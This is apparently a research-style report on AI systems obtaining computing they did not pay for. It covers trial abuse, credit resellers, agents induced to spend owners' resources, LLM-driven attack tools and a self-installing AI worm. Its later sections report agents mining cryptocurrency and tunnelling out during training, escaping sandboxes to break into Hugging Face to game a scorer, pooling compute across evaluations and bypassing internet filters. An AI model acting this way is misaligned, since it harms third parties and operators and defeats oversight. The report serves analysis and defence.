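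Stripe's figures for free trial abuse are also hard to reconcile, because they show it rising at different rates. Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials over the four months to February. In May, Stripe's Emily Sands told Fortune (2026) that such abuse had "more than doubled" in six months and had accelerated sharply in the last month.

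Lin and Wang say that Stripe blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies in two months, saving them an estimated $4.4 million in computing, or about $8 a trial. Every's *Transcript* of an interview with Stripe's head of data describes a large AI company that spent $25 on model use for each trial. Only 4 per cent of its trial users became paying customers, so it spent $625 on trials for every customer it gained.

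Fortune reports that a Stripe client raised its conversion rate from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3 by blocking fraudulent accounts. This may be the same company, since 1 in 25 is also 4 per cent. If the company turned away nobody who would have paid, it must have blocked about 88 of every 100 trials, leaving 12 users, four of whom paid. At $25 each, the 88 blocked trials would have cost it $2,200.

In the largest individual case, one user opened more than 86,000 accounts at one AI company and never made a legitimate payment. Stripe does not give the cost. If every account had used $8 of computing, the total would have been $688,000, but many accounts may have used little or nothing.

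Some companies have responded by giving less away. Jacob Witt, a product manager at the coding company Cursor, said in Stripe's talk that free trials had come to cost about as much in model use as some groups of paying customers. Cursor began asking for a credit card and later dropped trials. Its free plan now covers only a few minutes of use.

Witt also described how Cursor didn't charge for requests that ended in an error, and its system treated a cancelled request as an error. Users exploited this by letting the agent write their code, cancelling at the last moment and keeping the result. This hardly mattered when requests ran for ten seconds and cost two or three cents. By the time Cursor closed the loophole, an agent could work for half an hour on a single request, which could cost $100.

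Kilo Code, another coding assistant, offered free credits when it launched in 2025. According to Stytch's *Stopping AI and LLM abuse*, attackers opened thousands of accounts to claim them, then resold the accounts or ran other people's requests through them. Kilo already required a Google login, but attackers could buy or create those in bulk, and CAPTCHAs worked only briefly. Kilo then started asking suspicious new users to verify a credit card, and many attackers left. Stytch sold Kilo the software that identifies suspicious users, and its account gives no figure for the losses.

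A company like Kilo probably loses more per dollar of free use than Anthropic or OpenAI would, because it buys model use from other companies, possibly at close to list price. SemiAnalysis's estimate suggested that a company running its own model loses only about a quarter of list price.

### Promotional credits for sale

Cloud companies also give new customers credit to spend on their services. In July 2026, Amazon offered $100 that customers could use for AI models on Bedrock, and another $100 for completing certain tasks. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a service called Poison Claude that pools accounts with these credits and charges 5 to 15 per cent of the official price per token.

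The budget ratio is therefore between 6.7 and 20, and a customer with $200 could buy $1,333 to $4,000 of computing. That is less than the $8,000 a month that Anthropic's own $200 plan allowed in June. The reseller suits people who want to spend less than $200, or who can't or don't want to open an account with Anthropic.

At its prices, Poison Claude earns $5 to $15 from each $100 of credit, so an account with only the basic credit has to cost less than that to buy or create. Even a small extra cost at sign-up could make the business unprofitable. Okta, which sells login software, recommends requiring a passkey, a login credential that stays on a person's device and is hard to produce in bulk.

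A configuration mistake revealed that Poison Claude had 881 users, of whom it listed 872 as active. Such a high share suggests that "active" means only that the user has an open account. If each of the 872 used $100 of credit a month, the service would need about 29 new accounts a day.

Most of this comes from Poison Claude's own website and advertisements. Okta thinks it "probable" that someone registered the accounts fraudulently but doesn't say who.

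Another service, Ecomagent, says it uses credits meant for startups. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credits, and Anthropic offers up to $100,000. Google's maximum equals the basic bonus from 3,500 Amazon accounts. But startups have to apply, so an operator would need a convincing story, as Parks did. The evidence that Ecomagent has such credits is weak. A sample response on its website carried a label from Google's cloud, but Okta found no such label when it tested the service.

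Okta also counted more than 105,000 automated attempts from 251 internet addresses to sign up for an AI video service. Its technical post dates them from June 2023 to July 2026, which would average fewer than 100 a day. Kirk says they took place within one month in 2026, or about 3,500 a day. The post probably has the wrong starting year. Neither account gives the number of successful attempts.

### The fraudulent accounts that copied Claude

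The number of fraudulent accounts is a poor measure of unpaid computing if some of their users paid. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They allegedly used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. None of the three had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

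Anthropic's totals don't distinguish free accounts from paid ones. Anthropic calls the accounts fraudulent and says their use broke its terms and regional restrictions, which would be true even if the companies had paid full price for every token. The average of about 670 exchanges per account doesn't show whether the accounts were free or paid either. The case shows that an organisation can keep using a service whose provider doesn't want it as a customer, but it isn't evidence of a budget ratio above 1.

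### Chatbots and agents that work for strangers

Some people get computing from a company that doesn't intend to offer a general-purpose model. Hou and colleagues cite a project that lets coding programs send requests to the customer-service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. Chipotle then pays for the computing those requests use. There is no published estimate of how much people used the project.

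An agent can offer a stranger more than a chatbot can, because its owner may have connected it to paid models, servers or GPUs. In *Beyond Direct Access*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would use such resources for someone with no right to them. They used a language model to help write 300 scenarios, each with three versions of the request. The agents worked in a simulated environment that recorded their actions, since an agent may claim to have finished a job it never started.

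The researchers compared two kinds of request. The stranger asked the agent either to hand over a resource, such as an API key, or to use it for them. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with four models running in OpenClaw. The last two columns cover requests to use computing resources.

| Model | Asked to hand over a resource | Asked to use any resource | Machines and GPUs | Quotas and budgets |
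|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.4% | 84.1% | 76.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 89.6% | 81.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.6% | 70.0% | 55.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.4% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 82.3% |

An agent that refuses to reveal a key will thus usually still spend the owner's money with it. In 83 per cent of its failed cases, Gemini simply didn't use the resource, and it refused or raised a concern about safety or permission in only 5 per cent, so its lower rate doesn't necessarily mean it was more careful.

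These rates partly reflect how OpenClaw works. In the tests without added defences, it received the request as an ordinary user's message, which an agent is supposed to follow. The model had to infer from the wording that the person wasn't entitled to the resource. An owner who lets only trusted people message an agent would avoid much of this problem, although a stranger's instructions could still reach it in a document or web page.

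The best existing defence that Zeng and colleagues tested reduced the attacks' success rate from 84.1 to 55.1 per cent, but it also stopped the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. They then built a check that compares the requester's verified identity with a fixed list of permissions before the agent starts. This reduced the success rate to 23.6 per cent and barely affected legitimate work. The remaining attacks presumably succeeded because the check relies on a language model to recognise which requests would use a valuable resource.

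The researchers also tried the attack on agents they had put online themselves. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, one used its paid model access to run an evaluation for a stranger. Another, in a Lark group chat, trained a model on its owner's GPU. These tests show that the attack can work outside a simulation, but not that criminals are using it. The study also doesn't measure how much computing a stranger could get before the owner noticed.

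### How this differs from theft

A free account, unlike a stolen key, stops working when its small allowance runs out, so anyone who wants more has to get another account. The table shows how this affects a small agent and a job the size of the Bun rewrite, which would cost $51,800 on Claude Opus 5.5.

| Free allowance | Value per account | Ten accounts | Accounts needed for the Bun job |
|---|---|---|---|
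| Trial, from Stripe's estimate of savings | $8 | $80 | 6,475 |
| Trial at the company with 4% conversion | $25 | $250 | 2,072 |
| Basic Amazon credit | $100 | $1,000 | 518 |

The trial values are what the trials cost the companies, which may be less than the list price. Many trials also wouldn't include the best models. Still, ten ordinary trials would cover roughly 140 to 430 hours of the light coding work in Anthropic's pricing example, which is plenty for one agent. A swarm would need hundreds or thousands of accounts, and whoever opened them would have to automate the sign-ups and avoid detection.

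The legal risk also differs. A developer who connects an agent to a free chat page has probably broken the provider's terms, and the usual penalty is losing a free account. Hou and colleagues avoid attributing malicious intent to the developers in their study. Using false identities and invalid payment cards can turn the same activity into fraud. Kirk says some of the resellers' customers may not immediately realise that they are breaking the provider's terms.

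## Attack agents that run on other people's machines

In most of the AI cases so far, somebody misused an account with a provider, and a person or a resale service used the output. An operator can also run an agent on other people's machines without permission. No provider can then stop the agent by cancelling a key, and the machines' owners may never know.

### An attack tool on an open model server

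Ollama, a free program for running downloadable models, doesn't require a password. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ollama in the Wild* that a standard installation accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but that some common setups accept them from anyone on the internet.

*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an operator who found such a server and connected an automated attack tool to it. Sysdig, where Michael Clark directs threat research, watched the tool for about eight and a half hours from 12 June 2026 and for another six and a half on 14 June. The tool ran elsewhere and used the model on the open server to choose its next step at each stage of an attack, from identifying a target's software to searching a captured machine for passwords. Each request it sent to the model contained the full instructions for that stage, so Sysdig could see how the tool was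 designed.

The operator was still building the tool, adding new stages during the first day and rewriting others several times. Every target was on a private network. Some were practice applications that the operator had apparently set up, and others had addresses of the kind used by HackTheBox, a training service for security testers. Crystal Morin told IT Brew that Sysdig hadn't seen the tool used against a third party, though she called it "definitely capable" of attacking a vulnerable one. Clark gives no success rate, so her claim is hard to judge. He also says the tool may have a legitimate purpose, although using the server without permission would still be illegal.

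Clark doesn't say who owned the server. It was quite possibly a decoy, since Sysdig could read everything the tool sent to it, and Clark says the owners of such servers usually aren't watching them.

The operator probably saved little money by using an open server. Clark thinks the financial reason for using one is clear, since the tool makes hundreds of model calls per attack and an open server is free and has no quota. But if the tool made 1,000 calls, each with 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, they would have cost about $1 on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at its launch price and $22.50 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most people who can write such a tool can afford either amount. Those two models were among the seven that the tool requested by name, and Ollama can't run either of them. Clark concludes that the operator had pointed a tool written for paid services at a free server.

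An open server also appeals to attackers because it doesn't ask for a name or payment card, and its owner is unlikely to cut off a user for sending attack instructions. The tool's first requests were for a version of Llama altered to stop it refusing requests. Storm-2139's customers wanted much the same things from stolen Azure accounts.

Price matters more for an agent that works for days. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who connected attack agents to decoy servers run by Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, in spring 2026. One agent had instructions of 140,000 characters, or roughly 35,000 tokens, that required it to take at least 2,000 steps. An agent like this resends its instructions at every step, so over 2,000 steps the instructions alone would come to 70 million tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, that would cost $280, or $14 if every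 token came from the cache. The operator would pay nothing on a free server, provided its model could handle instructions that long.

The same operator had given the agent a real target, a French auction site, and Zenity Labs blocked the attempt. A second operator sent definitions of 150 attack tools but named no target, and the third sent only test messages. So at least one person has tried to attack an outside site with what looked like somebody else's computing power, although the operator in Sysdig's case kept to practice targets.

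In May 2026, Sysdig had also recorded an agent that gained access to an internal database. Sysdig couldn't see where that agent's model ran, so nobody knows who paid for it. None of these cases involves both a completed attack on a real victim and a model known to have run on someone else's machine.

### How much open computing there is

Clark says researchers have catalogued roughly 175,000 exposed Ollama servers, but an operator would find far fewer on any given day. Xu and colleagues scanned the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 and found exposed servers at 152,137 addresses in total, but at an average of 13,254 a day. On the last day they found 16,059.

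About a quarter of the addresses answered on only one day, and half answered on five days or fewer. Some owners had presumably closed their servers, while others may have changed address. But 10.3 per cent answered on at least 90 days. These accounted for at least 29 per cent of all daily sightings, so an operator who picked a server at random had a fair chance of getting one that would last.

The scan doesn't show how useful the servers were. Ollama runs on anything from a laptop to a large rented machine, and some of the servers were probably decoys. If each server produced 50 tokens a second, it would make 4.3 million tokens a day. If a provider charged 20 cents per million tokens for the same small model, that output would be worth 86 cents a day per server, or roughly $14,000 a day for all 16,059 servers.

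Both the speed and the price are guesses, and a few servers with large models could raise the total a lot. But Google saw charges of over $100,000 in a day at one company whose account had been hijacked to use hosted models. Open servers look like a poor substitute for a stolen account if an operator wants a lot of computing.

Some Ollama servers, however, can pass requests on to much larger models hosted elsewhere. A stranger who reaches such a server may get far more computing power than the machine itself can supply, and the owner may be billed.

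### What visitors to decoy servers wanted

The best evidence about who looks for open servers comes from *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026). The researchers wrote two versions of a decoy that imitates Ollama but has no model behind it. The simpler version gives every prompt the same answer. The more elaborate one stores a visitor's earlier requests, does basic sums and repeats words when asked. They put one copy of each version on a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and another on a university network.

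The four decoys ran for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, and received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. Elzer and colleagues' counts show what the requests were for, although the paper doesn't sort visitors by motive.

| Purpose of the request | Requests | Share | Addresses that made one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the server or its models | 230,841 | 79.4% | at least 1,072 |
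| Output from a model | 56,063 | 19.3% | 1,013 to 1,196 |
| Downloading, creating or changing models | 3,983 | 1.4% | 45 to 78 |

The address counts are ranges because one address could make several kinds of request. Between 36 and 43 per cent of the addresses requested output at least once, so at most that share were seeking free inference from these servers. The rest only requested information about the servers or tried to change something on them, and some of these belonged to legitimate services that catalogue what is on the internet.

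Even the requests for output were mostly tests, and almost nobody was getting useful work out of the decoys. Of the 55,819 prompts that the researchers sorted, 57 per cent were sums. Another 18 per cent asked the model to repeat or reverse some text, or just said hello. Only 2,059, or 3.7 per cent, asked for general knowledge, creative writing or code, and these were at most 63 different texts sent repeatedly, such as "What is the capital of France?"

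More visitors may have wanted to do so. A visitor who sends an arithmetic problem is probably checking whether a real model is there, and the simpler decoys would have failed that check. The more elaborate decoys received 1,820 requests in chat format, compared with 1,021 for the simpler ones, but only 174 addresses sent any such requests, so a few persistent visitors could explain the difference. About 9,600 of the requests for output named models for which Ollama forwards requests to a hosted service, so some visitors seem to have wanted more than the machine's own computing power.

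Someone may also have been reselling access to the model. Elzer and colleagues found 172 hidden instructions telling the model to pretend to be a more capable one, either Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2. A relay that charged customers for a better model but supplied a free one would have reason to send such instructions. This is only a guess, since the researchers treat the instructions as attempts to manipulate the model and don't mention resale.

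Some visitors tried to mine cryptocurrency on the server, read passwords and keys stored on it, or plant a message demanding Bitcoin, rather than get answers from a model. Forty-five addresses sent 3,832 requests to download models. More than half of these were tests with invented names, but 501 were for models altered to remove refusals.

The researchers found no case of a visitor using a decoy to attack a third party. Some requests offered the model tools for reading and writing files, as an agent's requests would. But an agent can do little with a server that only does arithmetic, so this study would have missed most operators of the kind that Sysdig and Zenity Labs saw.

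### A worm that carries its own model

An operator who relies on open servers has to find machines whose owners have already installed a model and left it open by mistake. In principle, an agent could instead break into machines and install a model itself. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports building an agent that does this in a laboratory.

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Older worms could exploit only the flaws their authors had chosen in advance. This one uses a language model to look for weaknesses in each machine and decide how to exploit them. When it takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it tries to install the model there, so that it no longer depends on anyone's account. Its makers designed it to take over machines, so it isn't acting against its operator's wishes when it does.

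The model has to be publicly downloadable and fit on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI are unsuitable because they can't be downloaded and are probably too large for many computers, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). The researchers used an unnamed model from 2025 and paired it with software that breaks the work into small steps and handles the routine parts.

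The worm's test network had 33 virtual machines, cut off from the internet and set up like a company's servers, workstations and small devices. Each of the 15 runs began with one copy of the worm and lasted seven days without human intervention. The table gives the averages.

| Result per run | Number | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% |
| Machines taken over with full administrative rights | 23.1 | 70% |
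| Machines running a new copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm exploited 23.1 of the network's 33 machines on average, or 70 per cent. Guan and colleagues write that it exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, which Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* (2026) rendered as "nearly three-quarters". That figure comes from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses identified, so it is the share of identified weaknesses that the worm went on to exploit. Their figure of 61.8 per cent for new copies does use all 33 machines. A setup error made one machine impossible to exploit in ten of the runs, but allowing for that raises the 70 per cent only to about 71.

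### What each new infection costs

Guan and colleagues say that the worm runs on stolen computing power and that each new infection therefore costs the attacker nothing. Their main experiment didn't test this, because the laboratory supplied the computing power.

Five of the 33 machines were supposed to have GPUs, but none had a real one in the 15 main runs. The researchers owned 30 GPUs and wanted to do all the runs at once, so they shared the GPUs among the runs, an average of two per run. Each copy of the worm sent its requests to the copy that had created it, and so on back to the first machine, which sent them to the shared GPUs. The runs therefore show how the worm spreads when it has a steady supply of outside computing power.

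In a separate test, the researchers gave the five machines real GPUs and gave the worm their administrator passwords, so that it only had to install itself. It got the model working on the captured machine and started a copy that could use it in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent). Copying itself without the model worked in 30 of the 32. With so few attempts, the true rate for the full installation could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 80 per cent. The researchers say the failures reflect their fragile software as much as any limit on the agent's abilities, and they think a more mature version could plausibly close much of the gap.

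The two experiments together give a rough estimate of how much computing power the worm could have captured. Across the 15 runs it took over GPU machines 56 times, an average of 3.7 of the five per run. If it got the model working on 68.8 per cent of those, it would have ended up with between two and three GPUs per run, slightly more than the laboratory supplied. By the end of a week on this network, the worm might therefore have been able to run on captured GPUs alone. It would have needed outside computing power until it captured the first GPU, and probably for some time after that.

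The other 28 machines could not run the model, so a copy of the worm on one of them sends its requests to a machine that can. Each such copy gives the worm another place to attack from, but it adds to the demand for computing without adding to the supply. The laboratory's pool could handle about ten requests at a time for each run, and by the end an average run had about 20 copies. An infection may therefore slow down every other copy even if it costs the attacker no money.

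The attacker also has to get the first GPU from somewhere. Guan and colleagues assume that the worm has already captured some on another network. An attacker starting from nothing could rent one for a week for $336, at $2 an hour. If the worm then captured 2.6 more GPUs and had each of them for half the week on average, the extra computing time would be worth about $437. The budget ratio would be 2.3, about what a customer of silver.inc got by buying access at 60 per cent off.

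The attacker could do much better by cancelling the rental as soon as a captured GPU was working. From then on, the ratio would rise for as long as the worm survived. The claim of zero cost is reasonable for a worm that has reached this stage, but it leaves out the cost of getting there.

Whether a worm can run on other people's machines depends on how common suitable GPUs are. In the test network, 15 per cent of the machines stood in for computers with an 80-gigabyte GPU, and few offices have a share close to that. The researchers estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with enough memory. But many of these are in the data centres of cloud and AI companies, so the total doesn't show how many a worm on an ordinary company's network could reach.

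If one machine in a hundred had a suitable GPU, a network of 33 machines would have a 28 per cent chance of containing at least one. On a network without one, the worm would depend entirely on outside computing power and would stop working if the defenders cut the connection. A worm could get around this by using stolen keys for hosted models, an option the researchers deliberately left out.

They also say that the worm has no single point of failure, because its copies can switch to another GPU when one goes down. The design may allow that, but the main runs didn't demonstrate it, because all requests went through the first machine. Switching that machine off would have left every copy without a model. Even in the intended design, a company could badly damage the worm by disconnecting the two or three GPUs it had captured.

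### Planted weaknesses and absent defenders

The researchers gave every machine at least one weakness that the worm could exploit. They also supplied logins for some machines, so the worm started with limited access there. Every machine could reach every other, whereas many companies divide their networks to stop an intruder from moving around. The test network had no antivirus software, no active firewall and nobody trying to stop the worm. Guan and colleagues say that the test measures how well the worm exploits weaknesses, not how well it finds the few weak machines in a well-defended network.

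A real network would probably have far fewer machines that the worm could exploit. If only one machine in ten had a weakness it could use, and it succeeded at the same rate as in the test, it would take over about two of the 33. Even if GPUs were as common as in the test, there would be a 72 per cent chance that neither of those two machines had one.

The worm was also slow and unreliable. The researchers' results for each machine add up to 996 attempts over the 15 runs, or about 66 per run, and about two thirds of them failed. On one machine the worm succeeded once in 54 tries. On average, a copy of the worm made hundreds of model calls per target, and the worm took about five days to reach half the network. The researchers add that a real attack could be slower, since an attacker with one GPU could face delays that their pool of GPUs avoided. Watchful defenders would have had days to notice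 dozens of failed break-ins.

The researchers chose some of these limits. They left out anything that would hide the worm, including ways of concealing its use of a victim's GPU, but an attacker would include them. Most failed attempts to exploit a weakness came from badly written code, which a better model would produce less often. Since the model only has to be downloadable and fit on one GPU, an attacker can replace it whenever somebody publishes a better one.

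Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* reports that not all experts see a reason to panic. The experiment gives good evidence that a small model can direct a worm through a network full of vulnerable machines. The evidence that the worm can supply its own computing power is weaker. It comes from 32 installation attempts, 22 of them successful, all on machines whose passwords the worm already had.

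## Agents that used compute they were not given

In every case so far, a person chose to use computing they hadn't paid for. Even the laboratory worm took over machines because its makers built it to. An agent might also use computing its operator didn't give it without anyone telling it to, and then an honest operator's budget could also be a poor guide to how much computing the agent can use.

The best-known example is ROME, a coding agent built by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. The team says that during training the agent mined cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer.

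### What the firewall recorded

ROME is an open-source model with 30 billion parameters, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning. In this method, the agent attempts many programming tasks, each in a sandbox (a closed-off environment where it can run commands), and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well.

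The team describes the incident in its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025). Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a badly configured network filter or an intruder.

But the alerts kept coming back at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the odd traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed the model starting the steps that led to the traffic. These steps were not part of the tasks or needed to complete them.

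In one episode, the agent set up a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. This kind of connection is opened from inside the network, so a firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't stop it, and the outside computer can then send commands back in. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on GPUs that the team had set aside for training, which slowed the training and raised its cost.

In response, the team wrote training examples in which an agent has similar chances to exceed its limits but stays within them. It also tightened the model's restrictions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

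### What the account leaves out

The team describes the incident in two paragraphs of a long report, without saying which coin the agent mined, how much it mined, how many GPUs it used or for how long. It mentions "multiple runs" without giving a number, doesn't identify the computer at the other end of the tunnel, and prints none of the commands. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded when Axios asked for comment in March 2026.

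The most useful missing fact is the wallet address that the mining software would have paid into. If the address belonged to a known criminal group, the most likely explanation would be that the agent had run somebody else's malware. The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and public code sometimes contains a hidden miner. An agent that ran such code during a task would leave much the same record, with a command in the model's log and mining traffic soon after. Malware also often scans the internal network and opens a backdoor.

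The team writes that the agent was "proactively initiating" these steps, which suggests something more deliberate than an unlucky installation, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the commands. A wallet created by the agent itself would be harder to explain as an accident, but the agent would also have had trouble using the money, because training attempts normally start afresh. A later attempt would not have had the wallet's key unless the agent had stored it outside the training environment.

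The team's account of the incident also doesn't explain how code in a sandbox got past the restrictions on its network access, or how it got a GPU to mine with. According to *Let It Flow*, one system runs and trains the model on GPUs, while another runs the sandboxes and restricts their network access.

Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case with an old warning from safety researchers that powerful AI systems will develop "convergent instrumental goals" whatever their overall mission. They reason that money and computing power help with almost any goal, so almost any such system has reason to acquire them. ROME is weak evidence for this because the team doesn't show that mining improved the agent's scores or that the agent planned to spend the coins.

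Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues wrote in *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026) that nobody had confirmed a real-world case of an AI system escaping human control, so they evidently didn't count ROME as one. The ROME team's records make it fairly credible that commands the agent ran led to the mining, but whether it set out to mine is an open question.

### Whose computing ROME used

Even if the team is right in every detail, ROME got no more computing than its operator had paid for, so the budget ratio was still 1. It put the operator's GPUs to a different use, so the operator got less useful work for its money.

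An agent could in principle gain resources of its own by mining cryptocurrency and spending it on computing that its operator didn't control, but it would lose most of the value in the exchange. A GPU that rents for $2 an hour costs $48 a day. In 2021, Parks got 28 cents of cryptocurrency per dollar of computing, and the rate is probably lower now. Even at his rate, a day's mining would earn about $13, enough to rent another GPU for less than seven hours. The operator's budget would still limit the total computing available to the agent.

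### The borrowed container in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents used machines that OpenAI hadn't paid for. In July 2026 the company was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software. The agents were in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. They got out through flaws in the service that supplied them with software packages, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how to fool the test's automatic scorer.

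On 9 July, one agent found an application that a customer was running on Modal, a company that rents out computing. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said the customer had left the application open for anyone on the internet to run code in. OpenAI's technical report says the agent exploited the application to take full control of the customer's container, the isolated environment the application ran in. Agents then used the container to launch attacks on Hugging Face and to pass requests to other sites. They also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

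In May, agents in an unrelated training run had found six Hugging Face login tokens that people had left exposed, and one agent had used a token to set up a small relay on Hugging Face's hosting service.

The budget ratio was therefore above 1, but probably only slightly. The container was useful to the agents as a place to attack from and a way onto the internet. Even at $1 an hour, five days of it would have cost about $120. METR reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them millions of tokens long. If the records averaged five million tokens and cost OpenAI $1 per million, running those agents cost $6,500, and the container raised the ratio to about 1.02. All of these prices are guesses. The Hugging Face servers would add to the ratio, though the agents used them to get at data and passwords, which takes little computing.

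Other people's AI accounts would have been worth far more, but the incident doesn't establish that the agents took anyone's access to a language model. They sent requests from the container to outside services, using exposed credentials they had found, but OpenAI doesn't name those services when it lists how the agents used the container. Its shorter report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), doesn't mention keys for AI models. The incident is still good evidence that agents will use strangers' machines and logins without being told to.

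The agents still depended on OpenAI to run the models that directed the attack. Early on 12 July many of their runs ended at about the same time, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. METR doesn't know why the runs ended, and it thinks the attack also faded because the agents had learned little about the scorer. An agent that had moved its own model to an outside machine could have carried on.

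### Using other agents' allotments

Some agents used one another's computing power to do more than their own allotment allowed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages through the package service. OpenAI says this let them "pool work and computing power across separate evaluations".

One agent, which called itself PHASEONE plus a second part that METR has withheld, sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. It often assigned agents to be "recruiters", which looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments likely to ruin their own tasks. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

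This resembles a relay that pools free accounts, except that OpenAI had paid for all the runs, so pooling didn't raise the budget ratio. But a cap on each agent no longer limited how much one agent could do. An operator running hundreds of agents therefore can't assume that each will use its share only for its own task.

Giving agents more compute didn't keep them within their limits either. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. Most of those that joined were also stuck, and more compute gave them more time to look for a way around their tasks. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93 per cent were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

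### A question to an outside chatbot

An agent in an OpenAI training run used outside inference on 20 September 2026. Press Trust of India (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the agent got past a filter on internet addresses and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run.

Unlike ROME, this agent obtained computing power from outside its allotment, but the amount was probably tiny. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, a 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer would cost 1.4 cents, so the agent would have had to ask a great many questions to make any difference to OpenAI's budget.

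The same behaviour could matter more to an operator with little money. The projects that Hou and colleagues studied show that an agent can use free chat pages as its model, so an agent with internet access could turn to them when its account is nearly empty. Its network traffic would still leave a trace. Bollinger and colleagues note that the most capable agents depend on a small number of cloud providers for each step of their reasoning, and they consider traffic to those providers the most reliable sign to watch for.

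### Tests of whether agents can get computing themselves

These incidents show what some agents did when an opportunity came up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has studied whether an agent could succeed if it set out to obtain computing. Its *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, April 2025) tests the abilities an agent would need to copy itself and keep running, including getting money and computing. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models could start machines with cloud companies, but they had trouble passing financial services' identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

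Those models are now well over a year old, so the results are a poor guide to what current agents would fail at. Some newer evidence about opening accounts comes from a cybersecurity test rather than a test of obtaining computing. OpenAI describes how, in this test at the same institute, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside companies that direct and relay internet traffic while it was looking for a way into a simulated network. The institute thinks the model may have done this partly because nobody had told it exactly how it could use the internet. Companies that relay traffic probably ask for less proof of identity than one that rents out GPUs.

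In the Hugging Face incident, agents also tried to open accounts, but OpenAI told METR it had seen no sign that they succeeded. They instead gained access with credentials that other people had left exposed. In the institute's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public. An agent that finds a working credential doesn't have to pass an identity check, because the credential's owner already has.

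## What ends a theft and who pays the bill

A stolen key is worth only what the thief can use before somebody cancels it or a limit takes effect. Some have worked for less than an hour and others for weeks.

### The first minutes after a leak

Entro, a company that sells protection for keys and machine accounts, published working Amazon keys on GitHub, the text-sharing site Pastebin and Reddit forums for developers to see what would happen. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports that somebody first tried a key an average of 17 minutes after it appeared, and after 9 minutes in the fastest case. Cabra mentions "a few" Amazon environments but doesn't give the number of keys, so the average may be based on very few.

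Most of the requests came from scripts, as expected if bots watch these sites for new keys. Others were labeled as coming from Firefox. Cabra attributes those to people, though a script can send the same label. One visitor first looked up the account's spending, and another checked nine times which AI models it could use. Hundreds of attempts to run a model followed.

All of them failed, because Entro had restricted the keys' permissions so that nobody could use them to run a model. The experiment therefore shows how quickly thieves find a key, but not how much computing they would have taken. It also shows that narrow permissions can stop thieves from running models with a stolen key.

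An intruder with broader permissions can be hard to remove. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes one who started with stolen Amazon credentials, gained administrator rights in under ten minutes with the help of language models, and then used 19 different identities. In the attacks that Google investigated in 2026, some intruders created spare accounts that would keep working even if the victim cancelled the original key. Help Net Security reports that one intruder disguised its account as an internal tool for optimising bills.

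### Forty minutes or three weeks

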